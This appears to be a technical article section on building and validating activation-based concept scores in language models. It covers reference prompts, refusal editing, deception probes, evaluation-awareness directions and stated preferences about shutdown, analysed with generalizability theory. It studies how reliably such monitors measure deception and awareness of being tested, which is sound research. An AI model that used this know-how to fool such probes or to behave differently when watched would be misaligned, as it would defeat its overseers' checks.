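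This is evidence that part of a contrast is stable even when its most visible tokens are not. It is weaker than the 20 out of 20 result might seem, because in three of the four contrasts the prompts differ at the token where Tuomi read the activation ("hot" against "cold", for example). A direction that encoded only the identity of that word might also pass. The sentiment contrast avoids this problem because both prompts end in "I". The test used the same references for all five models, so it does not show what would happen with other wordings.

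### A neutral prompt set

Many concepts have no clear opposite, so researchers often replace $\mu_-$ with $\mu_0$, the mean activation on prompts that do not involve the concept. *EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for steering, applies the same formula whether the reference prompts are opposite to the concept or independent of it. Neutral text tends to lie off the line between a concept and its opposite, so an anger score built with a neutral reference also measures general emotional intensity. Such a score may be acceptable for detecting emotional text, but it distinguishes anger from excitement poorly.

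The neutral texts also have to resemble the target in every other respect. Tuomi took the activation for "My grandmother said that the hot dog was" and subtracted the mean for 100 English prose sentences of the same length. At layer 20 the result still produced words like "not" and "made". Food words dominated only in the later layers, whereas the hot-and-cold pair had produced them from layer 8. The result was even noisier when Tuomi subtracted a mean over arbitrary web text, including code and lists. If all the neutral texts are in a different format from the target texts, the score will partly measure format.

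### The grand mean over many concepts

Researchers who study a whole family of concepts can subtract the family's average:

$$d_i = \mu_i - \bar\mu, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mu_j .$$

This removes whatever the prompts for all $k$ concepts share, including genre and, for emotions, emotional language in general. No one has to decide what counts as neutral. The resulting score measures how much more a text resembles joy, for example, than it resembles the average emotion on the list.

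Some recipes that look different give the same direction. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared each of eight emotions with the mean of the other seven. Since

$$\mu_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mu_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(\mu_i - \bar\mu),$$

their vectors are simply 8/7 as long as the grand-mean ones. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut for cases without matched prompts, which is to subtract the mean of the entire dataset. If a share $p$ of the dataset shows the target behaviour, the result is $(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_-$ is the mean of all the remaining examples. The shortcut therefore cancels exactly what subtracting the remaining examples would cancel, and any difference in topic between the two groups stays in the direction.

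The best-known use of the grand mean is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). They have not released their code or texts, but *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method in detail and repeats much of it on Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. For each story, Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations from the 50th token onward, then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the grand mean. Because every emotion had the same topics, the subtraction should cancel most of the effect of topic.

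Hollowell then computed the principal components of the 171 vectors, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. The first component correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. The second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.67, compared with 0.66. These figures also reflect a cleaning step, described below. With only 45 emotions in the comparison, differences of this size could easily come from sampling.

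The grand mean has a weakness: it depends on which emotions are on the list. In Hollowell's data, 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the negative half of the pleasantness axis. Human ratings of the words predicted slightly more negative placements than Gemma gave, so Hollowell attributed the tilt to the list rather than the model. Zero on this axis is the average for the list, which may not be neutral. Adding twenty cheerful words would push every existing emotion toward the negative side. Psychometricians use a similar convention when they make item difficulties sum to zero.

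The list also affects the axes. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between the second component and arousal dropped to 0.43. Another research group had found no single arousal component using 27 emotions, and Hollowell's result suggests the short list was the reason.

### Projecting out the main components of neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors also responded to features unrelated to emotion, so they added the cleaning step. They computed the principal components $u_1,\dots,u_m$ of activations on neutral text, kept enough of them to explain 50% of the variance, and removed them from each vector:

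$$d' = d - \sum_{k=1}^{m}(d\cdot u_k)\,u_k .$$

Unlike subtracting a neutral mean, this removes the directions along which neutral texts vary, on the assumption that those directions are unrelated to the concept. If neutral texts vary in formality, for example, and formality is part of how the model represents calm, the method will also remove part of that representation.

The original neutral texts are unpublished, so Hollowell reconstructed them by generating 500 dialogues from the published prompt, five on each of the 100 topics. Projecting out their main components removed 18% of the variance in Gemma's emotion vectors. This modestly improved the vectors' correlation with pleasantness, from 0.68 to 0.72, and with arousal, from 0.62 to 0.67. The same procedure applied to Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer had run, raised the correlation with pleasantness from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered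 the correlation with arousal from 0.28 to 0.18.

Khan and colleagues saw a much larger effect in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each emotion's direction separated that emotion's texts from those of the other seven. Averaged over emotions and layers, the AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger. At the layer they selected in each model, a single component explained over 99% of the variance among neutral texts, so any threshold from 30% to 70% would have removed only that component.

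A component that dominant is unlikely to be about meaning. It may come from the enormous activation that language models often have at the first token, which Tuomi measured in Phi-2 as about twenty times as long as the rest. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a text, so a huge first activation would count for more in short texts. The component they removed may therefore largely reflect text length. Hollowell's averages started at the 50th token and would have avoided this problem.

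Cleaning helped much less when Khan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all eight emotion scores. On a set of tweets, accuracy went from 88.7% to 88.0% in the smaller model and from 90.7% to 90.1% in the larger. A classifier with eight scores can probably cancel a shared disturbance by weighting some scores positively and others negatively. Someone who uses one projection at a time can't do this, so cleaning matters more for them.

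van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tried the emotion-vector method on a smaller scale, with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. Hollowell had 1,200 stories per emotion. If the stories vary equally in both studies, the sampling error in each mean is about $\sqrt{1200/9} \approx 11.5$ times as large with nine. The formula in the smaller study also has no grand-mean term. That makes no difference to its main results, because computing principal components involves subtracting the mean anyway, but it would have raised the cosines between emotions.

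They used two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each write a full set of stories. Despite the small samples, pleasantness correlated strongly with the first component, at between 0.72 and 0.83 at the best layer for every pairing of model and stories. The correlation between arousal and the second component depended on which model had written the stories. It reached at most 0.21 on Apertus's stories, but 0.45 and 0.41 on Gemma's. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference seems to come from the texts.

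### The median score on a control corpus

The methods so far change the direction. A builder who is satisfied with the direction can still choose a zero point by scoring a large collection $C$ of ordinary text and subtracting the median:

$$s(h) = h\cdot\hat d - \operatorname{median}_{c\in C}\,(c\cdot\hat d).$$

Subtracting the median score of ordinary text removes the constant offset that every direction has in every model. A positive score then means that a text scores higher than at least half of ordinary text. The median is safer than the mean because corpora contain outliers. For control scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 42, the median is 2 and the mean is 10. Hollowell found such outliers in natural text: 36 of the 171 emotion vectors had their highest value on the digit in an anonymised name such as "NAME_1".

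Subtracting the median can change how concepts rank within one text, because each direction has its own median. Suppose a text scores 5 for joy and 4 for fear, and the medians are 3 and 1. After subtraction the scores are 2 and 3, so fear ranks above joy.

The method assumes that the control corpus resembles the texts the score will be used on. In a related comparison, Hollowell measured how far each emotion's own stories lay above 47,274 natural documents, in standard deviations of the natural text. The median was 2.08, and no emotion fell below 1. "Playful" reached 3.86, while "troubled" and "upset" stayed below 1.2, probably because mild distress is common in ordinary writing. Those two would probably score higher against a corpus that contains little distress, such as appliance manuals.

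### Affine concept editing

Steering methods have a zero point too, although for a long time researchers rarely chose it deliberately. A popular method called directional ablation removes a concept by setting the activation's projection on its direction to zero. This treats the origin of activation space as the place where the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, objected that typical activations are often far from the origin and that most behaviours are normally present to some degree. They made the zero point an explicit term, $v_0$, and measured the amount of a concept in an activation $v$ as

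$$\alpha = \frac{r\cdot(v - v_0)}{|r|^2}, \qquad r = \mu_+ - \mu_- .$$

Setting $v_0 = \mu_-$ gives $\alpha = 0$ at the mean of the reference prompts and $\alpha = 1$ at the mean of the target prompts. To edit an activation, they removed its component along $r$, put back the component that $\mu_-$ has, and added as much of $r$ as they wanted:

$$v' = v - \operatorname{proj}_r(v) + \operatorname{proj}_r(\mu_-) + \alpha r .$$

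Suppose that prompts the model answers average 8 along $r$ and prompts it refuses average 12. A prompt at 9 has $\alpha = 0.25$ because it is a quarter of the way from the first average to the second. If the zero point were the origin instead, the prompt would have $\alpha = 2.25$ and would seem to be well past the typical refusal. Ablation would move the prompt to 0, which is 8 below the answered average, even though the two averages are only 4 apart. Affine editing with $\alpha = 0$ would move it to 8.

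Marshall and colleagues tested this on refusal in ten models. In one, the recurrent network Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablation produced gibberish while affine editing produced coherent text. In Llama 3 8B, affine editing controlled refusal more consistently across harmful and harmless prompts than adding a steering vector did. The best settings were about −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1, so the two means only roughly marked the ends of the scale.

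In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) clarified when the extra term matters. They proved that ordinary ablation is the least disruptive affine way to remove a concept's linear trace if activations have zero mean and vary equally and independently in all directions. For activations in general, the optimal formula leaves the overall mean unchanged, whereas Marshall and colleagues chose a different zero point. In the example above, with equal numbers of answered and refused prompts and the same even spread around the mean, the optimal formula would move activations to 10 rather than 8.

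*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked five steering methods on three models. Ablation and affine editing were the most consistently effective at changing refusal and bias, but all five methods had side effects on other behaviours. The benchmark does not isolate the effect of the zero point, because ablation acted on every layer and affine editing on only one.

### Several references

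A builder who distrusts any single reference can use several. Averaging the differences is the same as subtracting the average reference:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\mu_+ - \mu_j) = \mu_+ - \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mu_j .$$

Averaging over several references tends to cancel the features that vary between them, leaving whatever separates the target from all of them. Tuomi averaged over "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog" as references for "hot dog". In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the highest-ranked food word at the noun from rank 17 to rank 3. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose only from rank 60 to rank 20.

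Averaging cannot remove something that all the references share. Every reference in Tuomi's list is both inedible and an animal, so the average direction still mixes "food" with "not a pet". Tuomi also reports that the five directions in Phi-2 had pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.84, and takes this as a sign that the food direction is stable. But all five are computed from the same "hot dog" activation, which would give cosines of about 0.5 even if the activations were unrelated vectors of equal length, and the similarity between the references would push the cosines higher.

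Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, used multiple references to find which words drive a text classifier's decision. They stored 30 reference activations per class and made a separate map of word importance with each. They tested each map by deleting the words it ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell, then discarded the maps that failed and averaged the rest. References from the same class as the text gave the worst maps, and references from other classes gave the best. Scoring a concept is a different task, but the same reasoning probably applies, since a reference that contains the target concept subtracts part of the signal.

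The separate scores are also worth keeping, because an average would hide any change in ranking from one reference to another. If one text outranks another with all five references, their order does not depend on which of the five the builder picked.

### Choosing by purpose

The zero point doesn't matter for ranking texts within one model, and the content of the reference prompts matters most. These prompts should resemble the texts the score is most likely to confuse with the target. For example, a deception detector that has to ignore fiction needs honest fiction among its references.

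*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much this choice matters. The researchers trained 2,000 deception classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, varying the framing pair, the layer, the factual statements and the tokens used. The framing pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer only 2.7%. With a general pair about an honest and a deceptive person, the AUROC was 0.374 on a dataset of lies told under pressure, worse than guessing. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

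That second figure is somewhat inflated, because they picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. Those pairs averaged 0.797 over ten datasets, compared with 0.689 for the general pair. A single pair selected on separate examples averaged 0.721. A builder who knows what kind of deception to expect may get some of the larger gain, but should confirm it on new data.

Setting a threshold requires a control corpus of ordinary text as well as a good direction. The median control score is only a starting point, since half of ordinary texts score above it. If false alarms on 1% of ordinary texts are tolerable, the threshold should be the 99th percentile of the control scores. A new threshold is needed whenever the kind of text changes, even if the model and direction stay the same.

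Comparing models is the most demanding use of the score. The models should at least process the same target, reference and control texts, and dividing each score by its spread on the control corpus puts the scores in a common unit. Projecting out neutral components is risky because the same 50% rule can remove very different things from different models, so it makes sense to report results with and without the projection.

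Even then, which model has the higher correlation can depend on the texts. In the data from van der Ben and colleagues, the peak correlation with arousal on the stories by Apertus was 0.21 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.17 for Apertus-8B. On the stories by Gemma, it was 0.41 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.45 for Apertus-8B. These gaps are small enough to be noise, so the results don't justify ranking either model above the other.

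## Measuring how much of a score comes from the prompt

After choosing a kind of reference, a researcher still has to word it, and many wordings would do equally well. To measure how much the wording matters, researchers can write several versions, score the same models on the same items with each, and compare the scores. Noël did this for evaluation awareness, using enough wordings to separate their effect from that of the model.

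### Thirty-six framing pairs on the same models

Noël wrote six passages that announce an evaluation, such as a supervised trial, a certification or a leaderboard. Six others describe ordinary use, or deployment, such as a private chat, a production API (a service that other software calls) or an agent partway through a job. Noël paired every evaluation passage with every deployment passage, a crossed design that gives 36 framing pairs. Both sides of each pair surround the same task text, so only the framings can make two directions differ.

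For each pair, Noël built a difference-in-means direction at every layer of a model, scored the 400 items of stages_oversight with it, and recorded the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. The main results come from four Qwen2.5 models. These are the scores for three pairs that share one evaluation framing, the supervised trial:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
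|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ran from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

Five of the six correlations were negative when the private chat was the deployment framing, and the sixth was within 0.005 of zero. Five of six were also negative when the certification was the evaluation framing. A researcher who happened to think of certification first would probably have reported that awareness declines with size.

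The trends in the scores are less dramatic than these correlations suggest. A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is, and the scores behind the +0.94 rise by a total of 0.047. The −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model's score, since the other three scores are nearly equal.

The ranking of the four models varied across the 36 pairs. The smallest model came first under 11 pairs and the largest under 14. Noël measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.066, compared with a median of 0.740 in simulations that had the same number of models and pairs but in which the models really differed.

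### How far the directions differ

Noël also compared the directions themselves, in ten models from four families. Two directions built from the same framing pair on separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, while those built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. The results were similar when Noël used only the last token's activation (0.984 and 0.352), so framing text does not dominate merely because it contains many of the tokens being averaged.

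Each direction is an evaluation mean minus a deployment mean, so it splits into a part common to all pairs, a part specific to its evaluation framing and a part specific to its deployment framing. Noël attributed 27.3%, 39.9% and 31.5% of the variance in the directions to these parts, respectively. The common part is the best candidate for evaluation awareness in general, but it would also contain anything else that all six evaluation framings share.

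These percentages imply that the average cosine of 0.375 slightly overstates the agreement between independently written pairs. The directions from two pairs should have a cosine of about 0.27 if the pairs share no framing, 0.67 if they share an evaluation framing, and 0.59 if they share a deployment framing. Of the 630 ways to pick two of the 36 pairs, 450 share neither framing, 90 share an evaluation framing, and 90 share a deployment framing. This gives a weighted average of 0.375, matching Noël's measurement. Two researchers working independently would normally share neither framing, so the angle between their directions would be closer to 74 degrees.

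In this design, a single task text was enough to recover a pair's direction almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.9925 to the direction from the full set. But in the contrast set that Manek used, where the questions differ from one another, the corresponding cosine was only 0.138. Building a direction from varied questions therefore requires many of them.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with human raters. If three teachers mark a set of essays, the marks reflect both the essays and the teachers, and three other teachers might have ranked the essays differently. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to measure how much the choice of raters affects the marks. Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that the theory is used to estimate how far a score would carry over to other conditions that the researcher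 considers equally acceptable.

The researcher first decides what the scores are supposed to tell apart, which is called the object of measurement. For Noël it is the model. Features of the procedure that could have been chosen differently are facets, here the framing pair and the sample of items. Noël divided the items into four blocks, so the Qwen2.5 data consist of 4 × 36 × 4 = 576 scores. Each score is a sum of effects:

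$$X_{mwi} = \mu + a_m + b_w + c_i + (ab)_{mw} + (ac)_{mi} + (bc)_{wi} + e_{mwi},$$

where $m$ is the model, $w$ the framing pair and $i$ the block of items. The variance of each effect is a variance component.

Only some of these effects can distort a comparison between models. Suppose one framing pair gives model A a score of 0.20 and model B a score of 0.15. A pair that gives 0.30 and 0.25 has a higher average, which $b_w$ captures, but the gap between the models is the same. A pair that gives 0.20 and 0.30 reverses the ranking. This requires an interaction, $(ab)_{mw}$, in which the effect of the wording depends on the model. If every item uses the same wording, averaging over more items does not remove that interaction.

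To estimate the components, researchers compare mean squares, which measure how much averages vary after adjusting for the number of scores in each. With 36 pairs and four blocks, the component for the model is

$$\sigma_m^2 = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mw} - MS_{mi} + MS_{res}}{36\times 4}.$$

The subtraction is needed because the models' interactions with the particular pairs and items used would make their averages vary somewhat even if the models were identical. The estimate can be negative, in which case researchers usually set it to zero.

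When scores are averaged over $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of items, the error that can disturb the ranking of models has the variance

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn},$$

where $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the variance of the residual $e_{mwi}$. The generalizability coefficient is the model's variance as a share of the model's variance and this error together:

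$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}.$$

The conventional minimum is 0.80. A stricter coefficient, $\Phi$, also counts as error the effects that shift all models together, and should be used for claims about a score's level.

Kishore gives an example with simulated data, in which language models mark 120 written requests. When the same model marked the requests five times with the same prompt, the marks agreed at 0.91 to 0.94 on a standard index, but the generalizability coefficient for one mark from one model with one prompt was only 0.74. Repeating the same procedure did not show the disagreement between procedures, much as the cosine of 0.9995 does not show the disagreement between framing pairs.

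### More items or more prompts

In Noël's Qwen2.5 data, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one framing pair, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018 and $\Phi$ was 0.014. Adding items could raise the coefficient only to 0.021, while adding framing pairs could raise it towards 0.541.

The published figures are enough to back-calculate the components and see why. Set $\sigma_m^2$ to 1. With unlimited pairs and four blocks, only the item term is left, and a limit of 0.541 requires $\sigma_{mi}^2$ to be about 3.4. Noël reports that the interaction between pair and model is 13.4 times as large, so $\sigma_{mw}^2$ is about 45.6. The coefficient of 0.018 then implies a residual of about 33. For one pair and four blocks,

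$$\frac{1}{1 + 45.6 + 3.4/4 + 33/4} = \frac{1}{55.7} \approx 0.018 .$$

Unlimited items would remove the last two terms but leave the 45.6, giving 1/46.6, or 0.021. The same back-calculated values give the coefficient for other designs:

| Framing pairs | 4 blocks of items | 40 blocks | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 36 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
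| Unlimited | 0.54 | 0.92 | 1 |

Extra items help quite a lot when there are many pairs but hardly at all when there is only one. The ceiling of 0.541 exists only because the number of blocks is fixed at four.

The coefficient also depends on whether the researcher wants to generalize beyond one framing pair. If they only want to compare these models under that pair, the pair is a fixed facet rather than a random one. Its interaction with the model then counts as signal, and the coefficient becomes (1 + 45.6)/55.7, or about 0.84. The score therefore reliably measures how a model responds to one particular pair of passages, but it is an extremely unreliable measure of evaluation awareness in general.

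### Why 36 pairs are not 36 independent draws

The table treats every framing pair as independent, but Noël's 36 pairs combine only six evaluation framings with six deployment framings. If one evaluation framing favours the 3B model, it does so in all six of its pairs, so averaging over the 36 pairs shrinks that error by a factor of six, not 36.

An analysis that ignores this structure makes the scores look much more reliable. According to Noël's formula for the bias, with six framings on each side, the flat analysis counts only one-seventh of the error that comes from the interaction between a model and one side of the contrast. For the full design, the coefficient was 0.257 with the two sides treated as crossed and 0.629 with the pairs treated as a flat list. (The components back-calculated above cannot produce 0.629, which is higher than their ceiling of 0.541, so it must come from a separate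 fit.)

Noël estimated that the interaction with the model was 7.4 times as large for the evaluation framing as for the deployment framing, with an interval of 1.03 to 52.8. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its size. A researcher with a limited budget should probably write more evaluation framings than deployment framings.

### Choices the published method leaves open

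A method's description can leave other choices unstated besides the framing pair. To reproduce the published scores, Noël had to decide which layers to include when taking the maximum, whether to drop the start-of-text token, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the published description, and added pipeline version as another facet.

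It was the largest single component, at 27.5% of the total variance. The coefficient was 0.526 with one version held fixed and 0.041 when the scores had to generalize across versions as well. Even seemingly trivial choices can affect the scores. At one point in the project, Windows-style line endings survived a file-format conversion and changed how the model split the text into tokens, which reversed the sign of a headline result.

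The choice of tokens can have a similar effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* scored six models with a single contrast between talking to a real user and talking to an AI evaluator. For the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the score at the last token separated the two kinds of prompt only in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8, and was near chance in later layers. The score averaged over all tokens also separated them in the middle layers.

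Picking the version that gives the cleanest results may not solve this problem, because the choice may not hold up on new prompts. An earlier draft of Noël's paper recommended leaving out the first and last layers because they behaved differently from the rest. When Noël tested this rule on new framing pairs, its effect on the coefficient could have been anywhere from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation.

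### Is the effect real?

One objection is that Noël created the variance by writing unusually varied framings. Noël replies that the correlations from the two studies that disagree about scaling both fall within the range from the 36 pairs, and that each group chose its wording independently. But Manek and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* both used the same 203 questions, written by Nguyen and colleagues, without changes. They therefore provide one example of ordinary practice rather than two, and a different choice of contrast questions cannot explain their disagreement. A simpler explanation is that they tested different models, and their pipelines may also have differed in some details.

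Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence that ordinary choices vary this much. Their six contrast sets were all intended to measure the same thing, but their AUROCs differed by up to 0.187 on one model. That is more than the 0.102 spread in the published scores for Noël's four models, but the six sets differed in more than wording. The size of Noël's framing component still depends on the framings Noël wrote, and a narrower set of framings would have made it smaller.

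Another objection is that a correlation across four models is mostly noise, so both signs are bound to appear. This is a fair point about the most striking version of Noël's result, that each of the six evaluation framings gave positive correlations with some deployment framings and negative correlations with others. If every sign were a coin toss, one evaluation framing would show both signs across its six deployment framings with probability $1 - 2(1/2)^6 \approx 0.97$, and all six would do so with probability of about 0.83. Pure noise would therefore usually produce this pattern.

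To rule out noise from the items, Noël split the items into halves 20 times and calculated each framing pair's slope on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776. Slopes from half the items are noisier than slopes from the full set, and the standard correction for this, $2r/(1+r)$, raises the correlation to 0.874. So a framing pair that gives a rising trend on some items generally gives one on others.

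This check used the same four models in both halves, so it shows that the slope reproduces on new items but not that it would reproduce on four new models of the same sizes. The slope may describe how one framing pair interacts with these four models and have little to do with size. That would still be a problem for a claim about scaling, and arguably a more serious one.

Noël repeated the experiment on Qwen3, both with and without its thinking mode, and on OLMo-2, which comes from a different developer:

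| Models | Sizes tested | Range of correlations | Share positive | Variance due to model | Coefficient, one pair and one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 6 | −0.654 to +0.977 | 67% | 2.3% | 0.053 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The general finding held in every group: both signs appeared, and the interaction between pair and model was larger than the variance due to the model. The exact figures varied. In OLMo-2, the model's share of the variance was about 16 times as large as in Qwen2.5, and a single framing pair would have given a positive trend five times out of six. The headline numbers come from Qwen2.5, which is the most extreme case.

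Four models are also very few for estimating how much models vary. With the back-calculated components, a standard 95% interval for a variance with three degrees of freedom runs from near zero to about 44 times the estimated $\sigma_m^2$. The single-pair coefficient could therefore be as high as 0.45. The estimate of 0.018 is very imprecise, but even the top of this rough range is well below 0.80.

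Adding models helps only if they are suitable. When Noël added SmolLM2, a family whose models are all below 2 billion parameters, the coefficient for generalizing across families on one framing pair rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. It rose because the new family's models were smaller than the others, which made the families easier to tell apart, not because the measurement had improved. A coefficient depends on the set of models as well as the procedure, and a more varied set will usually produce a higher one.

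### Error or a real difference between concepts?

Natarajan and colleagues also found that the prompt explains most of the variance. In their deception classifiers, the framing pair explained 70.6% of the variance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% when they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. On Llama, the layer explained 5.8%, the factual statements used in training 4.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.3%. They think the wording matters because there are many kinds of deception and each pair picks out a different one. On this view, the variance is a finding about deception, whereas Noël would treat it as measurement error.

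Variation between prompts is error if they ask about the same thing, but may be informative if they ask about different things. The calculation produces a large component in both cases, so the percentages alone cannot distinguish them. Under Kishore's rule, a paraphrase that changes the construct is a different instrument rather than another version of the same prompt.

Natarajan and colleagues found some evidence that the differences are meaningful. They generated test sets for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and applied a classifier built for each type to every set. The matching classifier ranked in the top three on 8 sets, compared with about three expected by chance. It also beat the classifier built from a general pair about honesty on 12 sets. Matching the wording to the type of deception should not help if the wording only adds noise.

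They also split each of their ten original datasets in half and picked the best classifier on one half. It came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and the two rankings correlated at 0.69. This is weaker support than it appears, because a badly worded prompt will do badly on both halves. Stable rankings show only that the effect of the wording is repeatable, as Noël's slopes also were.

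Scores from six of the classifiers, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at between 0.84 and 0.97, which is evidence against many distinct types of deception. Many classifiers also did well on some of the generated test sets regardless of type. The researchers acknowledge that part of what the classifiers detect is probably a general signal of deceptive intent.

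A better test would include several wordings for each type of deception, to show whether the variance comes mostly from real differences between types or from error due to wording. Much of the material already exists, because Natarajan and colleagues wrote 34 pairs that varied the phrasing without targeting a type, alongside 23 pairs on specific behaviours. Seven of the 23 concerned non-deceptive behaviours, such as joking, and including pairs like these would raise the share of variance due to the prompt.

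Their figure is not directly comparable with Noël's because they analysed each model separately. An analysis of a single model cannot distinguish a prompt that works well on every model from one that happens to suit that model, and only the second kind of effect would disrupt a comparison between models.

Noël's framings raise the same question. Being monitored by supervisors and being ranked on a leaderboard are both evaluations, but a model might reasonably represent them differently. If it does, researchers can report a reliable score for each, but they can't call any one of those scores "evaluation awareness" and compare models on it, because the ranking would depend on which kind of evaluation they chose.

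### The same problem in measured preferences

The same problem arises in measuring language models' stated preferences. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 matters, such as being shut down, losing their memory and doing repetitive work. Each model got five formats per matter, each repeated five times. Two formats required a choice between described outcomes, two required the point at which a cost would outweigh a reward, and one required an exchange rate between outcomes.

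Hung measured each model's profile across the 15 outcomes. Of the variance between models' profiles, 87.6% depended on the format. Some apparent dependence on format arises by chance, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which every format measured the same underlying preferences. The format-dependent share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%.

The generalizability coefficient was 0.051 with one format and one answer per question, and 0.348 with the full design of five formats and five answers per question. Doubling the number of answers would have raised it to 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would have raised it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

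Formats of the same type agreed closely. Choosing between outcomes and predicting one's own choice gave profiles that correlated at 0.99, so the five formats amounted to at most four. Formats of different types agreed little, with correlations of 0.01 and −0.29 between forced choice and the two cost-and-reward formats. The negative correlation might come from a wording mistake in one format, which Hung could not rule out. A threshold and an exchange rate are also different quantities, so some of the disagreement may come from asking different questions rather than from unreliable answers.

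Only five of the eight models had the complete data that the analysis required. Claude was among the three that Hung had to exclude, partly because it answered zero to every scored question about exchange rates.

The average also hides large differences between outcomes. For human oversight, the coefficient was 0.894, so the formats largely agree on whether a model would keep or lose it. For the deletion of a model's weights and three other outcomes, the coefficient was zero. Evaluation awareness might be equally uneven, with some kinds of evaluation ranking models in much the same order under any wording.

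The prompt is not always the largest source of variance. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applied generalizability theory to model outputs under three common prompting strategies, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. The variance due to the prompt, including its interactions with the model, was small relative to the other sources. Researchers have to measure the prompt's share for the score in question rather than assume a figure from another study.

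### How many prompts to use and what to report

To compare models, a researcher can run a pilot with several framings on each side, estimate the variance components and solve the formula for the number of pairs. For a coefficient of 0.80, the error has to be a quarter of the model's variance, so

$$k = \frac{\sigma_{mw}^2 + \sigma_{res}^2/n}{\sigma_m^2/4 - \sigma_{mi}^2/n}.$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, as it is for Noël's Qwen2.5 data with four blocks, no number of prompts will be enough until the researcher adds items. Even with unlimited items, the back-calculated components would require about 180 pairs.

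Noël's estimate that around nine pairs would be enough is too generous, because it depends on models differing as much as their published scores imply. The published scores for the four models span 0.102, while the averages over 36 framing pairs span only 0.023. Each published score comes from a single contrast set, so the spread of these scores includes the interaction between prompt and model. The back-calculated components imply that single-pair scores would spread about four times as widely as the averages, and the published scores spread 4.4 times as widely. The published spread could therefore be mostly an effect of the prompt.

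The estimate for OLMo-2 is more solid, because Noël measured the variance between its models instead of assuming it. That estimate is ten pairs, which makes ten a sensible minimum for comparing models, though it may not be enough. When Noël analysed the two sides of the contrast separately, the requirement on Qwen2.5 rose to 56 evaluation framings.

Kishore recommends defining the construct before writing any prompts. For evaluation awareness, this means deciding whether a leaderboard and a supervised trial count as the same thing. Kishore then recommends varying only details that should not affect the score and having two experts confirm that the prompt versions are equivalent. Near-identical paraphrases would make the score look more reliable than it is.

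The same method works for ranking texts within one model. The text becomes the object of measurement, and the interaction between text and framing pair is the component that makes the ranking unreliable. A builder can score a few hundred texts with ten directions and check how often two texts swap order between directions.

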